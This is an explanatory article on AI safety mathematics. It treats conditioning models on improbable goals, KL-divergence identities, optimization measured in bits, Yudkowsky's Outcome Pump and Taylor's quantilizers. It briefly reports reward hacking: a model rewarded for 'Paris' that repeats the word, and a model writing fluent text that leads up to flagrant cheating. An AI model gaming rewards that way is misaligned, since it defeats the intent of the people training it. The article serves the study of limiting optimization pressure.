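# Conditioning on improbable outcomes as a measure and limit of optimization pressure

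## Conditioning a model on an outcome, and counting how unlikely it was

A predictive model assigns probabilities to things that might happen, such as tomorrow's weather for a weather model or the text that follows a given opening for a language model. Mathematically, the model is a probability distribution P over a set of possible outputs or futures, each denoted x. To condition P on an event E, we suppose that E occurs, remove every x in which E fails, and scale up the remaining probabilities by the same factor so that they sum to one.

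P(x | E) = P(x) / P(E) if x is in E, and 0 if it is not

P is the *base model*, or prior, and E is the *target event*. P(E) is the total probability that the base model assigns to E before conditioning. P(x | E), where the bar means "given", is the *conditioned model*, which some papers call the filtered model.

Most everyday uses of the formula start from something already observed, such as a test result. It works just as well when E is something somebody wants to happen, and then it yields a plan. For example, "What did the builders probably do, given that the bridge is still standing after two hundred years?" is a request for engineering advice in the form of a prediction. The answer will resemble ordinary building practice if most bridges last that long, but conditioning has to steer it far from ordinary practice if almost none do. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this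 steering is just optimization (pushing outcomes toward a goal) under a more reassuring name, or stays mild so long as the goal was not too unlikely, and both sides need a way to measure it.

### Planning by conditioning

Planning this way predates language models. In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) treated actions as hidden variables with their own prior probabilities, inside a model of how actions lead to states. To plan, one computes the probabilities of the actions given that the goal state is reached within a set number of steps.

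For example, a lock with ten switches, each up or down, has 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and exactly one of them opens it. The base model describes somebody who sets the switches at random and then tries the handle, and it includes a correct account of the lock's mechanism. Each x is a combination together with what the handle does. Conditioning on "the lock opens" eliminates 1,023 possibilities and gives the remaining one probability 1, and the planner reads the switch positions off it. The base model already contained the mechanism, so conditioning on the goal added no information about the lock here and only picked out the relevant part of the model.

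Real actions seldom guarantee their results. For an action a, Bayes' rule covers the general case:

P(a | E) = P(a) × P(E | a) / P(E)

An action gains probability in proportion to how much it raises the chance of the goal. *Planning from Pixels using Inverse Dynamics Models* (2020) applies the same reasoning one action at a time, comparing the chance of reaching the goal with and without each action. On the lock, the chance of opening starts at 1 in 1,024. Each correct switch doubles it, so it is 1 in 512 after the first switch and 1 after the tenth. Someone who could read these chances off the model would need only ten steps, but this usually isn't possible. The same paper points out that the search may be hard even with a perfect model, since in many environments the action sequences that miss the goal vastly outnumber those that reach it.

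The recipe is still in use. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) describes it as building a generative model over actions or trajectories, conditioning that model on the goal, and deriving the policy (the rule for choosing actions) from the result. Goals can also come in degrees. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no event with a "preference prior" over trajectories, which gives better futures more weight without having to rule any out. The improbability of a yes-or-no event is easier to calculate, and most of the safety argument is about such events.

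The idea entered AI safety through language models. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests treating large language models as predictive models of the world and getting useful work out of them by carefully choosing what to condition on. It describes this as the safest known way to elicit capabilities up to the level that humans could plausibly reach, but offers no hope that the method will scale indefinitely.

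Conditioning a language model on how a text begins is easy, because it only requires a prompt. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each with a probability that depends on the tokens before it. Supplying the opening words and letting the model continue therefore gives exactly the conditioned model, as *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) points out. Most goals concern the end of the text or its effects, and there is no such shortcut for those. If a story has to end happily, for example, its opening sentences have to change too, to anticipate the ending.

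### Bits of improbability

The natural unit for "how unlikely" is the bit. An event has

log₂ (1 / P(E))

bits of improbability, which is the number of times one must halve certainty to get down to P(E). A fair coin landing heads has 1 bit. The lock opening has 10, one for each switch. An event with a chance of one in a million has 19.9.

When probabilities multiply, bits add. Getting the first three switches right is a 3-bit event, and getting the other seven right given that is a 7-bit event, so getting all ten right is a 10-bit event. The number of bits depends on the model as well as the event. Someone who already knows five of the switches has a different P, and under it the same lock opening is a 5-bit event.

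We can roughly measure how unlikely an outcome is for a real model by sampling. Kim and colleagues drew about a million outputs from each of two small language models and counted how many met a condition. About 0.23% of thirty-token texts from Gemma-2B contained the string "amazing", so that condition is worth nearly 9 bits. The other model, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories, completed stories that opened badly. About 0.5% of its completions ended on a sentence that a classifier scored as joyful with more than 98% confidence, so a happy ending is worth between 7 and 8 bits.

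### The smallest change that guarantees the goal

Bits of improbability describe an event. To say how far a *changed model* lies from the original, one needs a comparison between distributions, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Take a changed model Q. Draw an output from Q, work out how many times more probable Q makes it than P does, and take the logarithm. The average over many draws is the divergence of Q from P:

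KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x) / P(x)]

The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are the same distribution. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to something that P rules out. Swapping Q and P generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give the answer in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

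How far does conditioning move a model, on this scale? Outputs outside E have probability zero in the conditioned model, so they contribute nothing to the average. For any x inside E, the definition of conditioning gives

P(x | E) / P(x) = 1 / P(E)

This ratio does not depend on x. Every output that survives gets the same boost. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore log₂ (1/P(E)) for every surviving output, and the average of a constant is that constant:

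KL(P(· | E) ‖ P) = log₂ (1 / P(E))

So the KL divergence of the conditioned model from the original model equals the improbability of the goal in bits, which is 10 for the lock.

There are other ways to guarantee a goal, and a further identity compares them. Let Q be any distribution that lies wholly inside E, in other words any changed model that never misses. For x in E, P(x) equals P(E) times P(x | E). Substituting that into the ratio splits it in two:

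Q(x) / P(x) = [Q(x) / P(x | E)] × [1 / P(E)]

Take logarithms, average over draws from Q, and the product becomes a sum:

KL(Q ‖ P) = log₂ (1 / P(E)) + KL(Q ‖ P(· | E))

For any Q that makes the goal certain, the KL divergence of Q from P equals the bits of the goal plus the KL divergence of Q from the conditioned model. The first term is the same for every such Q, and the second is zero only if Q is the conditioned model. Conditioning is therefore the smallest change to P that makes the goal certain. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the identity for countable sets of outputs such as texts. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, prove it for much more general spaces.

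Only one distribution opens the original lock every time, so that example can't show a model moving further from the base model than the goal requires. Suppose instead that four of the 1,024 combinations work. The goal now has probability 1 in 256, or 8 bits, and the conditioned model gives each working combination a probability of one quarter. A model that always gives the same working combination also opens the lock every time, but it is 10 bits from the base model. Of these, 8 are for the goal and 2 come from narrowing four working combinations to one, which the goal doesn't require. The number of extra bits also depends on which output the model always gives. Dymetman uses a toy base model with five outputs. Three are valid, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, so validity is a 1-bit event. A model that always gives the first valid output is 3.3 bits from the base model, while one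 that always gives the second is 2.2 bits away, because the base model gives the second a higher probability.

Conditioning preserves the relative odds of outputs that satisfy the constraint. Kim and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one saying that potatoes were first cultivated in South America and the other that they were first cultivated in Africa. If both satisfy the constraint and the base model makes the true one a hundred times likelier, it is still a hundred times likelier after conditioning. This is a good reason to prefer conditioning to a cruder method of forcing the goal, since whatever the base model has learned about the world carries over to the outputs that remain. As a safety property, it is weaker than it may sound, because conditioning is the smallest change only among changes that make the goal certain, and if the goal was a 60-bit event, that change is 60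 bits.

All of this requires P(E) to be greater than zero. As P(E) shrinks, the number of bits grows without limit, and at zero the conditioned model becomes ambiguous. Trésor and Lukashchuk give an example with two independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, where the task is to find the distribution of the first draw given that the two are exactly equal. If "equal" is written as "their difference is 0", the most likely value of the first draw is zero, but if it is written as "their ratio is 1", the probability density at zero is zero. Both phrasings describe the same event, and the textbook rules give no reason to prefer either. Standard language models avoid this ambiguity because they give every finite text a positive probability.

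### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed measuring optimization in bits. His post *Measuring Optimization Power* considers an agent, or any other process that steers, and a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. The measure depends on the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process achieved. The number of bits is the base-two logarithm of one over that share. An outcome in the best millionth of the possibilities gets about 20 bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second-best outcome out of eight gets 2 bits.

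Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) describes the same quantity in terms of halving. An outcome at the 50th percentile has 1 bit, an outcome at the 75th has 2, and each further bit halves the remaining probability. One of his examples ranks three coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads gets 3 bits, because it is one of eight possible sequences. Two heads gets 1 bit, because four of the eight sequences do at least that well.

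Yudkowsky's measure closely resembles conditioning. Let E be the event that an outcome is at least as good as the one achieved. If we weight outcomes by the base model's probabilities, his number is log₂(1/P(E)), the bits of improbability of E. For the lock, both counts give 10 because every combination is equally likely and the only ranking is open over shut.

The two measures can differ because they set the threshold at different times. Whoever conditions a model chooses E in advance, whereas Yudkowsky's threshold depends on the outcome that occurred. With the three coins, "at least two heads" is a 1-bit request. Conditioning on it yields three heads a quarter of the time, so the results average 1.5 bits by his measure. Unconditioned coins still average about 0.8 bits, so a single impressive outcome is a poor guide to how much anyone asked for.

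The larger difference is in what counts as a possibility. The simplest version of Yudkowsky's measure gives every outcome equal weight. He also allows other weightings, and describes the number as how improbable the event would be "relative to some prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities", in a world with no optimizers. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* similarly replaces the plain count with a default distribution over what would happen under no action or some default action.

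A predictive model's P is usually neither of these. The real world is full of people pursuing goals, and a model trained on it assigns a fairly high probability to their success. Suppose that the person at the lock is probably its owner, and the model assigns a 90% chance to the lock opening. Then "the lock opens" counts for about 0.15 bits under the model's P, compared with 10 bits if someone were flicking switches at random. In Yudkowsky's example, one would need far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. A passable speech in blank verse is far less improbable than that under the P of a language model trained on a great deal of English drama.

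The KL identities measure how far a request pushes a given model using the model's own distribution P, so a count based on uniform probabilities is right only where the model is uniform too. But a count under P can be low even when the result reflects a lot of optimization, because the base model has already absorbed that optimization from the people it learned from. Yudkowsky noticed something similar in how people judge cleverness. A solution that comes easily to a human seems probable, so it earns little credit, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. Altair accepts that there is not always a clear, objective way to measure optimization, and that the more one assumes about a system, the less surprising its successes become. Whether a measure that depends on these assumptions can indicate danger is a separate and harder question.

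### Drawing until it works, or training once

The simplest way to sample from P(x | E) is *rejection sampling*, which means drawing outputs from the base model and discarding each one until a checking procedure, called a verifier, finds one that is in E. On the lock, this means setting the switches at random and trying the handle, then resetting them at random after each failure until the handle turns. Rejection sampling gives exactly the conditioned model, as Kim and colleagues show, because it preserves the base model's relative odds among outputs that pass the verifier.

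If each draw succeeds with probability P(E), a success takes 1/P(E) draws on average. An event of k bits has P(E) = 1/2ᵏ, so it takes an average of 2ᵏ draws. The lock takes 1,024 tries, a text containing "amazing" takes Gemma-2B about 430, and a joyful ending takes the story model about 200. A 20-bit event takes around a million draws, and a 60-bit event takes about a billion billion. Smarter sampling methods can sometimes do better, particularly when there are hints along the way, like a switch that clicks when it is in the right position.

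The other route is *amortization*, which means doing the search once, during training, and then producing good outputs directly. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) contrasts methods that optimize each answer afresh with methods that learn a function from situations to answers. Someone who has found the combination and written it down can open the lock on the first try from then on. Someone who has opened thousands of locks from the same factory may be able to look at a new one and set the switches correctly without searching. Yudkowsky ran into the problem of how to count this effort with Deep Blue, the chess computer. Its programmers only had to write it once, but it has to search anew in every game.

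By the KL identity, a trained model that always opens the lock has a KL divergence of at least 10 bits from the original base model, as does the output of rejection sampling. KL divergence depends only on the two distributions, not on how one was produced from the other. Under the trained model's own probabilities, however, the lock opening is a 0-bit event.

Getting an outcome of k bits takes either about 2ᵏ draws from the base model or a model trained to produce it directly. We don't yet know whether k helps predict how dangerous the result will be, or whether the answer is the same for both methods.

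## The view that conditioning on an unlikely outcome is itself optimization

People who hold that conditioning is itself optimization argue from cases like rejection sampling, which can open a combination lock without a plan or any understanding of locks. It finds the same combination a locksmith would. They judge optimization by how reliably a process reaches an improbable goal, and a system that only conditions can reach one as reliably as a system that searches for the best option.

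### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, a tiny time machine connected to sensors. It resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. In the story's physics, no future containing a reset ever happens, so a user who specifies heads and then flips a coin sees it land heads on the first flip.

The pump applies rejection sampling to the world, where P is the physical chance of each possible future and E is the outcome the user enters. Among the futures that satisfy the request, it delivers each with probability proportional to its original chance, so the user is most likely to get the route to the goal that was already most likely. The pump has no beliefs or preferences and never compares routes.

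In the story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with his mother inside. The pump doesn't accept English, so he holds up a photo of her for the sensors to match and asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Both futures meet the request, as a rescue by firefighters would, and which one the pump produces depends only on how probable each one was.

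Yudkowsky's moral is that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality. In a note from May 2024, he stresses that the pump isn't an AI and that the essay is about how much it takes to specify what people value, not whether a machine could understand it. But the pump also shows that a system can do a lot of steering without any planning.

Whether conditioning produces an outcome by a strange route depends on P, the distribution being conditioned. For the Outcome Pump, P is the physical probabilities given the exact state of the building at that moment, which may not match what a bystander would expect. A predictive model trained on human records has a different P, in which people mostly leave burning buildings through doors.

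If the request is too improbable, the pump breaks down before the outcome occurs. This follows from conditioning on no reset, because a jammed pump doesn't reset either. If the goal has 40 bits of improbability and a jam has 30, a jam is 1,024 times as likely as the goal, so the user will almost always get a broken pump.

Users can also express degrees of preference by giving outcomes different reset probabilities. Suppose the pump resets 99% of the time on heads and 1% of the time on tails. Heads then survives 1% of the time and tails 99%, so the odds go from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails. For a machine that pays out an unknown amount of money, Yudkowsky suggests a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, which makes $100 ten times as likely to survive. In general, each future's final probability is proportional to P(x) times its chance of surviving. The formal argument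 derives the same expression from a system that does maximize something.

### Maximizing reward at a price

Suppose each output x earns a reward r(x), and we want a changed model Q that earns a high average reward without moving too far from P. A common objective for training language models is

J(Q) = Σ Q(x) r(x) − β × KL(Q ‖ P)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty of β for each unit of divergence, where β is positive. Natural logarithms are more convenient here, so the divergence is in nats.

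To find the best Q, define the *tilted distribution*, which multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the reward and then rescales:

P_β(x) = P(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ P(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(Q ‖ P_β) = KL(Q ‖ P) − (1/β) Σ Q(x) r(x) + ln Z

and multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

J(Q) = β ln Z − β × KL(Q ‖ P_β)

The first term is the same for every Q. The second is zero when Q is the tilted distribution P_β and negative otherwise, so P_β is the unique maximizer of J. Dymetman gives this proof and adds that it is also useful when Q must come from a restricted set, because maximizing J over that set means getting Q as close as possible to P_β.

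This is the Outcome Pump's formula with exp(r(x)/β) in place of the chance of surviving a reset. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance*, a tutorial on steering generative models, uses the same device to interpret rewards as evidence, describing a hypothetical sampler that accepts each output with a probability proportional to its weight. So a pump with graded resets produces the same distribution as a system that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, even though the pump doesn't maximize anything.

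For a yes-or-no goal, let r be 1 inside E and 0 outside it. Outputs in E get a factor of e^(1/β), the others get a factor of 1, and therefore

odds of success under P_β = e^(1/β) × odds of success under P

Dymetman's toy model has five outputs, the first three of which are valid, and the odds of success start at 1 to 1. Lowering β changes the probabilities as follows.

| β | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Chance of a valid output |
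|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.388 | 0.317 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.358 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 99.3% |
| Conditioned model | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Output 2 is 2.2 times as likely as output 1 in every row. The tilt only moves probability from invalid outputs to valid ones. Dymetman proves that the tilted distribution converges to the conditioned model as β goes to 0, as measured by the probability of each output, the total difference between the two distributions, and the KL divergence of the conditioned model from the tilted one. The KL divergence in the other direction is infinite for every positive β, because the tilted distribution leaves a little probability on outputs to which the conditioned model gives zero probability.

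The penalty β has to approach zero without reaching it, because at β = 0 every model that always succeeds scores 1, including one that always gives output 1. At β = 0.1 the conditioned model scores 0.93, always giving output 2 scores 0.85, and always giving output 1 scores 0.77. Even a very small penalty makes the conditioned model score higher than every other model that guarantees success.

So conditioning is the limit of reward maximization as the penalty for diverging from the base model goes to zero. This is the best argument for the view, and it runs against the intuition that conditioning is gentler than reward maximization. At β = 0.1, reward maximization multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000. It then reaches a 10-bit goal (one with probability 2⁻¹⁰ under the base model) 96% of the time, but a 20-bit goal only 2% of the time. With a fixed penalty, a maximizer therefore mostly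 forgoes goals that are too improbable. Conditioning reaches both goals with certainty, however much divergence that requires.

Settling for less than certainty saves bits. If a model must succeed with probability μ, the smallest possible divergence from P, now in bits, is

μ log₂ [μ / P(E)] + (1 − μ) log₂ [(1 − μ) / (1 − P(E))]

Opening the lock half the time takes about 4 bits, opening it 90% of the time takes 8.5, and opening it every time takes the full 10. The value of β alone doesn't measure how hard a system is steering, because the β needed for a given success rate also depends on the base model. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% takes a β of 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time.

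### Two readings of the same identity

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from this mathematics. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding its outputs. They treat P as a prior belief and exp(r(x)/β) as evidence, which Bayes' rule combines into the tilted distribution. Training then amounts to variational inference, a standard technique for finding the closest match to the tilted distribution among those the network can represent. If the preference is yes-or-no, such as never using a curse word, the tilted distribution is the base model's distribution with the offending texts filtered out.

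Korbak and colleagues argue that the method works because of the KL term. Reward alone pushes a model toward a handful of top-scoring outputs. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the forum version of their paper, describes a language model that was rewarded for texts containing the word "Paris" and learned to repeat the word as often as it could, although one mention earned the full reward. By contrast, methods that minimize a divergence without using reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for thinking about fine-tuning language models.

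The equivalence between KL-regularized reinforcement learning and conditioning runs both ways, so it can't settle which description is the real one, and choosing either description doesn't make the resulting distribution safer or more dangerous. The disagreement is about what the base model is for. One commenter on the forum post wrote that the best action usually isn't random, so a trained model should often converge on a single answer, and that staying close to the original distribution feels like a hack. In the commenter's view, anyone who wants variety should reward it. The commenter valued the KL penalty for practical reasons, because it keeps the model exploring and gives the learned reward time to keep up.

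Another commenter disagreed strongly, arguing that if people never learn to give reliable feedback on something as complex as telling the truth, staying near existing data is an important protection against exploiting their mistakes. The commenter added that this is also principled if one wants a good predictor, because the penalty lets us interpret the feedback as picking out one conditioned distribution. A further reply attributed the disagreement to different goals, since someone who wants a decision-maker will see P as scaffolding, while someone who wants a predictor will see it as most of the value.

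*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum post from May 2025, suggests that the penalty might make today's training less like an Outcome Pump. Its author's impression is that bizarre solutions were common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and are fairly uncommon in language models. Newer training methods limit how much each update can change the model's behaviour. Suppose that training rewards a model for leading grandma out through the front door and penalizes it for leaving her inside. According to the post, that model will generally not blow up the building, even if it expects a high reward for doing so, unless similar strategies have worked for it before.

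Other possible explanations include scale and training on human text, both of which the post raises. It also concedes that these methods limit how much the model's actions change, while we want to limit how much outcomes change. Several of the methods compare the model only with its previous version, so many small changes can add up to a large departure from the base model. A reply to the post adds that the penalty mostly works at the level of sentences. It keeps the prose natural but does little to constrain long-term plans, and a model can still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead up to flagrant cheating. The arithmetic seems to support the reply. If the base model follows a dishonest plan one time in sixteen, always following it needs only 4 bits, and the formula doesn't depend on what the plan does.

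### Choosing a distribution and choosing an output

In an online discussion of argmax, the operation of picking the plan with the highest score, AI safety researchers debated how far conditioning is equivalent to optimization. Every scoring procedure makes mistakes, and a search over enough plans will find ones that score well because of those mistakes. Participants disagreed about whether sampling from a conditioned model avoids this problem or is argmax in another form.

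One participant used the tilted distribution to argue that conditioning and optimization are the same thing. On this argument, conditioned sampling is argmax with a penalty for departing from the base model, so the standard worries about argmax also apply to it. The participant admitted that the match isn't perfect, because conditioning multiplies some probabilities by zero and tilting never does. This difference disappears as β goes to 0. Supporters of this view also held that the important cases are conditions with extremely low probability.

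The other side pointed out that the two procedures are different code with different kinds of output. One participant suggested that human planning resembles an image generator, with a model of plausible plans nudged by a check on whether the plan achieves the goal. Without that model, maximizing the check gives nonsense that happens to pass. This side accepted that the conditioned model is the best distribution for a certain objective, but denied that a sample drawn from it is the best sample for any objective.

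Someone else pointed out that *any* procedure can count as argmax if we invent a score that gives 1 to whatever the procedure returns and 0 to everything else. The reply was that this trivial translation doesn't let us apply any known facts about argmax, whereas the KL version does. Whether known facts carry over is the right test, but the KL version fails it in an example from the same discussion.

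In one example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is used to write a 600-token essay praising a company. One method samples five essays and keeps the one that a sentiment classifier rates most positive, which should mostly give reasonable essays. The other considers every possible text, adds a multiple of its log-probability to its sentiment score, and returns the text with the highest total. The participant who proposed the example expected the second method to produce something like "good good good" for 600 tokens, even though it appears to be exactly "argmax with a cost for leaving the prior."

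The KL penalty has two parts, and the second method leaves one of them out:

−KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) ln P(x) + H(Q), where H(Q) = −Σ Q(x) ln Q(x)

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which measures how widely Q spreads its probability. A model that always gives the same output x has zero entropy, so its score J is r(x) + β ln P(x), which the second method maximizes. The second method therefore finds the best Q among models with a single output, but the best Q overall usually varies its output. In Dymetman's toy model, the second method would return output 2 every time because it is the most likely valid output, while the conditioned model gives output 2 only 44% of the time.

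If, for illustration, each token of an ordinary essay carries about 3 bits of surprise, any particular 600-token essay carries 1,800 bits. There are around 2^1800 such essays, and together they hold nearly all of the probability. A repetitive text of the same length might need 50 bits to start and 0.1 bits per token after that, or 110 bits. It is then 2^1690 times as likely as any particular ordinary essay, yet sampling would almost never produce it. Real models may also assign too much probability to such texts, because they learned to predict one token at a time and a page of repetition is unlike anything they trained on. Korbak and colleagues note that even in translation, a language model's single most likely output is often poor.

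So a conditioned sample isn't approximately an argmax over outputs, and the stronger claim of equivalence is wrong. But the view is weakest for mild conditions like the one in this example. Keeping the best of five essays applies between 2 and 3 bits of selection, and the view is about conditions far less likely than that. If the condition is a sentiment score higher than any ordinary essay can reach, E contains only abnormal outputs such as the repetitive text, and conditioning is as certain to return one of them as a search would be. When exactly one output satisfies the condition, as with the original lock, conditioning and argmax give the same result.

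But an improbable condition doesn't have to be narrow in this way. A particular 100-token opening, at 3 bits per token, is a 300-bit event. Supplying it as a prompt conditions on that event, and the model usually continues in ordinary prose. Image generators likewise produce ordinary-looking pictures of things that almost certainly never appeared together in their training data. Conditioning comes close to argmax when the condition is an extreme score, because this leaves only the outputs that the scorer rates most highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. One participant expected the result to be mostly failure or nonsense, while the other thought that a capable enough system might have large and robust effects on the world.

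### How the sample gets made

The identity fixes the target distribution but not how a system draws from it. Rejection sampling needs no foresight. The Outcome Pump can rely on it because its resets use no resources, but a real system uses resources on every draw, so it has a strong incentive to find a shortcut. For text, *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* gives an exact rule for sampling from the conditioned model one token at a time. This is Bayes' rule for actions again, with each token as an action. The rule multiplies each token's base probability by the factor by which that token raises the chance of E.

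Suppose a model opens a story gloomily 90% of the time and cheerfully 10% of the time. Gloomy openings lead to a happy ending 1% of the time and cheerful ones 20% of the time, so 2.9% of all stories end happily. Conditioning on a happy ending raises the chance of a cheerful opening from 10% to 69%.

To follow this rule exactly, it needs the true probability of eventual success after every partial text. The tutorial calls the logarithm of that probability the soft value function, and computing it requires summing over all possible continuations. A planner similarly needs an estimate of how promising each position is, which gives some practical support to the view that conditioning is optimization. A system that could quickly condition on any 60-bit goal would have to do the equivalent of a search, unless it already had knowledge that made the search unnecessary.

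A random sampler given enough tries, a planner with perfect forecasts and a perfectly trained network would all have the same output distribution, so the identity doesn't distinguish between them. The sampler uses the goal only through its verifier, while the planner evaluates every intermediate step. Korbak and colleagues separate defining the desired distribution from approximating it, and note that each can go wrong on its own. The identity covers only the definition. In practice, training often approximates the target badly, for instance by producing a much narrower range of outputs than the conditioned model would.

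The derivation also assumes that P is known and that the system produces the whole output itself. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), show that a popular way of treating reinforcement learning as inference fails to account for how an agent's actions affect what it observes, which matters when the agent doesn't know how its environment works. For example, it can be worth trying an unfamiliar slot machine to find out how often it pays, even if the familiar one looks slightly better. A commenter on the forum version of Korbak's paper raised a problem with language models that query a search engine or talk to a person. Part of the resulting text comes from outside the model, so the best policy is no longer just the right distribution over texts.

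This difficulty does not arise for the Outcome Pump, because it selects the environment's behaviour along with the user's. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and asks the pump for wealth may well win the lottery. A predictive model conditioned on the same person becoming rich can also return a story about a winning ticket, but a reader who then buys a ticket will almost certainly lose.

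## The view that a small number of bits keeps optimization safe

Even if conditioning is a form of optimization, whoever does it can choose how much to apply. At 0 bits, the conditioned model is the base model. Each additional bit halves the share of outputs that meet the condition, so after one or two bits the model still mostly does what it would have done anyway. On this view, a system stays about as safe as its base model as long as the number of bits is small.

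### Taylor's quantilizer

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the idea precise with a design called a *quantilizer*. A q-quantilizer ranks the base model's outputs by a utility score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the base model's probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%. A 1-quantilizer is the base model itself, and as q approaches 0, the quantilizer approaches a maximizer limited to outputs the base model could produce.

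MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, suggests using a base model of what humans are likely to do. In its example, an AI has the goal of reducing cancer. A badly written utility function might highly rank a plan to make some other fatal illness more common, because that would reduce cancer deaths. But humans almost never do such things, so a quantilizer is unlikely to pick that plan.

A quantilizer is a model conditioned on the event E that the score is in the top fraction q. This event has probability q, so the conditioning takes log₂(1/q) bits. Outputs above the threshold get probability P(x)/q and outputs below it get 0. When several outputs tie at the threshold, they share the remaining probability.

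### The guarantee and its proof

Let Q be the quantilizer's distribution. By construction, no output becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was:

Q(x) ≤ P(x) / q

Now let c(x) be the harm that output x does, where harm can be zero but never negative. Multiply both sides by c(x) and add up over all outputs:

Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(x) c(x)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base model's. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 10 times the base model's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The proof does not use the utility score, so the bound holds however badly the score is written, and it holds even if nobody knows what c is.

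Taylor also proved that no other method gets more utility under the same guarantee. If a system made some output more than 1/q times likelier, and that output were the only harmful one, expected harm would rise by more than the permitted factor. A system that meets the guarantee for every possible harm therefore can't make any output more than 1/q times likelier. Under that cap, a system gets the most utility by giving the best output as much probability as the cap allows, then doing the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

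*Another view of quantilizers* (2016), also by Taylor, reaches the same design from a different starting point. Suppose the score estimates the true value and is accurate on average over the base model's outputs. It can still be very wrong about a rare output, which hardly affects the average, and a maximizer may well choose that output. Someone who wants the best result in the worst case consistent with that assumption should quantilize for some q, or do nothing if even that can't guarantee a positive result.

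The guarantee depends on how we measure the bits. KL divergence is an average, so a model can stay close to P on that measure while making one output far more likely. Suppose the base model does something disastrous once in a million outputs. A changed model with a KL divergence of 1 bit could do it about 7% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 also uses 1 bit, but can't do it more than twice in a million outputs. A small KL penalty in training therefore doesn't come with Taylor's guarantee.

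### Turning the dial

The table shows how far optimization pressure can be increased. It uses the same base model, in which one output in a million is disastrous, and assumes that utility scores follow a bell curve. The draws are the average number of samples that rejection sampling needs.

| Bits | Draws per output | Average score, in standard deviations above the base model's mean | Upper bound on the chance of disaster |
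|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.25 | 1 in 31,250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.37 | 1 in 977 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 4.23 | 1 in 31 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4.96 | none |

At 20 bits the formula gives a number slightly above 1, so it no longer limits the probability of disaster. The bound is a worst case, which the quantilizer reaches only if all the disastrous outputs score in the top fraction. If disasters are unrelated to the score, their probability stays at one in a million at every setting. However, the bound is per output, so someone who uses the 10-bit quantilizer a thousand times could expect about one disaster in the worst case.

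The score rises quickly at first and then more slowly, while the bound worsens at a constant rate. This favours a low setting, at least for goals that can be partly achieved. The ten-switch combination lock allows no partial success, and a 9-bit quantilizer opens it only half the time.

Choosing a safe number of bits requires knowing how often the base model does something terrible. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe, whereas picking as selectively as possible might leave only bad apples. It then raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected error. It also warns that increasing the number of bits seems to improve performance while the risk grows unseen until a possibly sudden failure.

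The best amount of selection is easy to calculate if the possible errors can be counted. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent explores every state of a small world where some states report a false reward. It then settles at random in a state whose observed reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above a threshold. The threshold with the best guarantee is 1 minus the square root of the share of states that might be corrupt. A larger share therefore calls for less selection, with a threshold of 0.9 if 1% of states might be corrupt and 0.5 if 25% might be.

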